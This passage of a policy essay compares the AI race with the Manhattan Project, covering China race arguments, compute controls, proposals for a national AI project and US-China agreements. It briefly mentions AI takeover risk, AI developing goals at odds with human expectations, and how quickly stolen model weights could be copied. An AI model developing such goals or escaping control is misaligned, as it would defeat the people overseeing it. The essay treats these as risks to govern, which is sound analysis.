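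Belfield and Ruhl are right that the fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but they are a little hard on Szilard. In 1939 he couldn't see inside German laboratories, and even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb justified substantial precautions. The mistake in their other example is harder to excuse. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. By late 1961 satellite photographs had revealed only about four ready to launch. Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have delayed the American build-up.

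### The argument about China

People now argue that America must build advanced AI before China does, much as the physicists argued that the bomb had to be built before Germany built one. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and notes that the people who promote the race story benefit from it. Leavy (2026) used the same argument against Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier within four days of its publication, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

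Hinton used the argument about China himself at first. Fortune (2023) reported that he told Reuters a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In his Channel 4 News interview, he rejected the argument that companies must keep building more powerful AI so that China does not overtake the West, according to Dir.bg. He wants to slow the race and have strict rules and reliable safeguards in place before anyone moves to AI that designs its own successors. In a PBS interview that the Chinese outlet Guancha translated and the news site ifeng carried that month, he said the owners of AI companies are largely the same people who advise the government not to slow them down.

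A distinction Hinton drew in Shanghai in 2025 helps explain the change. He said governments won't cooperate on threats they pose to one another, such as cyberattacks, but should be able to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, because none of them wants one.

In 1939 it mattered a great deal who would build the bomb first, because Hitler would have controlled a German one. If Hinton is right that people will not be able to control a superintelligent system, it matters much less whose laboratory builds it. The case for worrying about China is stronger for AI that does what its owners want, such as breaking into an enemy's computers or planning an attack. Anyone who thinks, as LeCun does, that engineers can keep AI under control therefore has more reason than Hinton to worry about China.

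The evidence for a race is also better than it was in the 1940s, because anyone can download and test the models Chinese companies publish instead of relying on rumours from refugees. The companies' goal is less clear. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese firms take human-level AI more seriously than superintelligence. An American programme to beat China to superintelligence could therefore be racing a competitor with a different goal.

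### No surrender date

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and after that nobody could use the threat of a German bomb as a reason to continue the Manhattan Project. AI companies have no single opponent whose surrender would remove their reason to continue. If one American company went bankrupt, the others would still be competing, and if all the Chinese companies gave up, the American ones would still be competing with each other. The companies also have no agreed endpoint, and one that announced human-level AI tomorrow would still want to sell a better model next year.

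A researcher who joined an AI company because of China therefore can't expect the kind of news Rotblat got in 1944. If she learned that the Chinese companies had fallen two years behind, her employer could say that this was no time to waste a lead.

Safety research can even make a race more dangerous. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues, who combined a model of arms races with a model of competition for patents. They found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that investing in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner. Here is a simple case with invented figures:

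| | Risk of disaster if the company releases now | Risk if it waits a year | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety research | 5% | 2% | Waits, because this removes 3 points of risk |
| After research that halves the risk | 2.5% | 1% | Releases now, because waiting removes only 1.5 points |

The research made the system safer at every date, but the public faces a risk of 2.5 per cent instead of 2. This only happens if the company would wait to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points but not by 1.5, which is more likely when a competitor is close behind.

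### Four years alone with the bomb

Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, so it could offer to give them up, and some of its officials briefly but seriously considered doing so. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, in their 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, call this a rare moment when great powers discussed how to avoid an arms race before having one. They date the opening from 1944 to 1951. The bomb had been so spectacular and the sense of crisis was so strong that officials listened to proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive or extreme.

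Zaidi and Dafoe blame the loss of support on the early Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy. They stress that secrecy damages trust between countries and makes it harder for officials to think a policy through, since fewer people can point out its flaws.

No country or company has a monopoly on AI, so none can make an offer like the American one. But a monopoly also makes rivals suspicious. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the two superpowers could agree on once each was vulnerable to the other. By that reasoning, the United States and China may find it easier to agree on AI while they are fairly close together. Boudreaux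 and colleagues still think an agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation with AI would be.

The American monopoly was short partly because the secrets leaked. The Soviet Union had the findings of Britain's MAUD committee within about three months. The security officers who compiled a thick file on Rotblat missed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one.

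In a 2022 study, Ord uses this record to criticise a popular plan for AI. Under the plan, a company or country gets well ahead of its rivals, then uses the lead to make its system safe before finishing it. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak about as fast as they did then, and rivals would stay close behind. Suppose a company is twelve months ahead, its main ideas leak after three months, and a rival needs another four to use them. The company then has seven months for safety work instead of twelve. Ord concludes that people shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build the most powerful systems.

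### Uranium and chips

Nobody can build an atomic bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments that want to stop the spread of bombs track these materials. Sastry and colleagues (2024) want to apply the same logic to compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies need to train large models. Chips have to be physically shipped, unlike algorithms, which people can email. Very few companies can make the best chips, and all of them depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits.

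| | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 6 kilograms of plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb | Tens of thousands of advanced chips for a leading model |
| How inspectors can find it | Radiation, and tiny traces on walls and equipment | Sales records, electricity use, heat and satellite photographs |
| Use from another country | Impossible without moving the material | Possible by renting chips over the internet |
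| Cost of a second copy | The same amount of material again | Almost nothing, once someone has trained the model |

Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues themselves point out two of these weaknesses. Chips aren't radioactive, so an inspector can't find them with a radiation detector. A very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city, but a country could spread the same chips across many ordinary buildings.

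The copying problem is worse. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The owner of stolen plutonium can discover the loss by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never know. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it.

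Engineers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years, and any limit on the number of chips would have to fall too. The minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb has fallen far more slowly, because it depends mainly on physics.

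The American government already uses chips as a point of control. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The rule addresses renting from abroad, but one country imposed it against another, and Chinese ministries objected. Global control would need both countries to accept inspectors. Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz also covers, thinks inspections could work about as well for AI as they have for nuclear weapons if they focus on chips and engineers develop the methods before governments need them.

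### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Some people in Washington want a single national project for AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be the first to build AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. It wanted the government to give long contracts to AI and data-centre companies, so private firms would still have done much of the work.

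A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Under it, the Energy Department is linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, both Manhattan Project sites, to train AI for research. The mission aims to speed up science, and companies still build the most powerful general models. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The appointment might give critics a clearer person to address, but the government still doesn't own the technology.

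The government's role in AI has moved a little closer to the one it had in the bomb project in 1942. It funds AI, buys it and sets rules about chips, and it uses the language of the bomb project. But it still can't stop American AI development by cancelling a budget.

There is a fair case for going further and creating one national project. It would end the race between American companies, which each company gives as a reason not to slow down. It could also put the best models under a single security system, and a president who became frightened could pause the work. An elected government would make the decisions now left to chief executives.

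The case against a single project is stronger, at least while the purpose is to win. *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams response to an Energy Department post calling for one, argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent and that fear of Germany kept them working after the threat had largely gone. It doesn't explain how its alternative, a global effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology, would get Chinese or American agreement, but it is right about dissent. Hinton can criticise AI on television, and employees can sign public letters, because their work isn't classified. In a secret project, they would have only one client to petition, and publishing the petition might be a crime.

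A national project could also provoke China. In March 2025 Alexandr Wang, who had bought the advertisement, joined Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt in arguing that a rival would be more likely to sabotage an American project's data centres than to let it pursue permanent superiority. They proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz describes as an arrangement in which each country holds back because the others could wreck its attempt. They adapted it from nuclear deterrence, although a country can recognise a missile attack much more easily than it can tell sabotage from a software fault.

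### Washington and Beijing

If no single government can stop AI, the United States and China are the two that matter most. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Washington-Moscow hotline, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

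Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the talks, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi had said in the summer that AI should always stay under human control. The day after they met, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports, but China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail.

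The most specific result concerns weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two men had agreed that people should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than President Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since no army was involved.

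Some Chinese officials may share Hinton's fear. Four days before Trump's remarks, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs quotes a China specialist who calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, but adds that the article does not ask anyone to slow down and may not represent policy.

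The two governments also still disagree over chips. Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who expects farm trade to be much easier to settle than AI. Secrecy is another obstacle. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, found that countries could share complicated nuclear safety technology only if they trusted each other a good deal, because explaining how a safeguard works can reveal how the weapon works. OpenAI would have the same worry about showing Chinese engineers how it contains its agents.

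### Bengio's comparison with arms control

In September Bengio asked for guardrails like those for nuclear weapons, The Straits Times reported, and much of his comparison holds despite these differences. The danger crosses borders, no country can remove it alone, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while they distrusted each other. They did so long after the Manhattan Project had ended, when several countries had bombs and no physicist could have stopped the work by writing to one president. The lack of a single project is therefore a bigger obstacle to repeating Szilard's petition than to negotiating a treaty.

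Ownership is a harder obstacle. The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they were promising to limit. Bengio says every company, especially American ones, must comply with future restrictions, so the United States would have to pass laws for its own industry before it could promise China anything on the industry's behalf.

Timing is the weakest part of the comparison. Nuclear arms control could work even after the weapons were deployed. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection, including Soviet ones that had been in service for about ten years. With AI, inspectors could never be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model, so a treaty against a dangerous kind of AI would have to take effect before anyone trained it.
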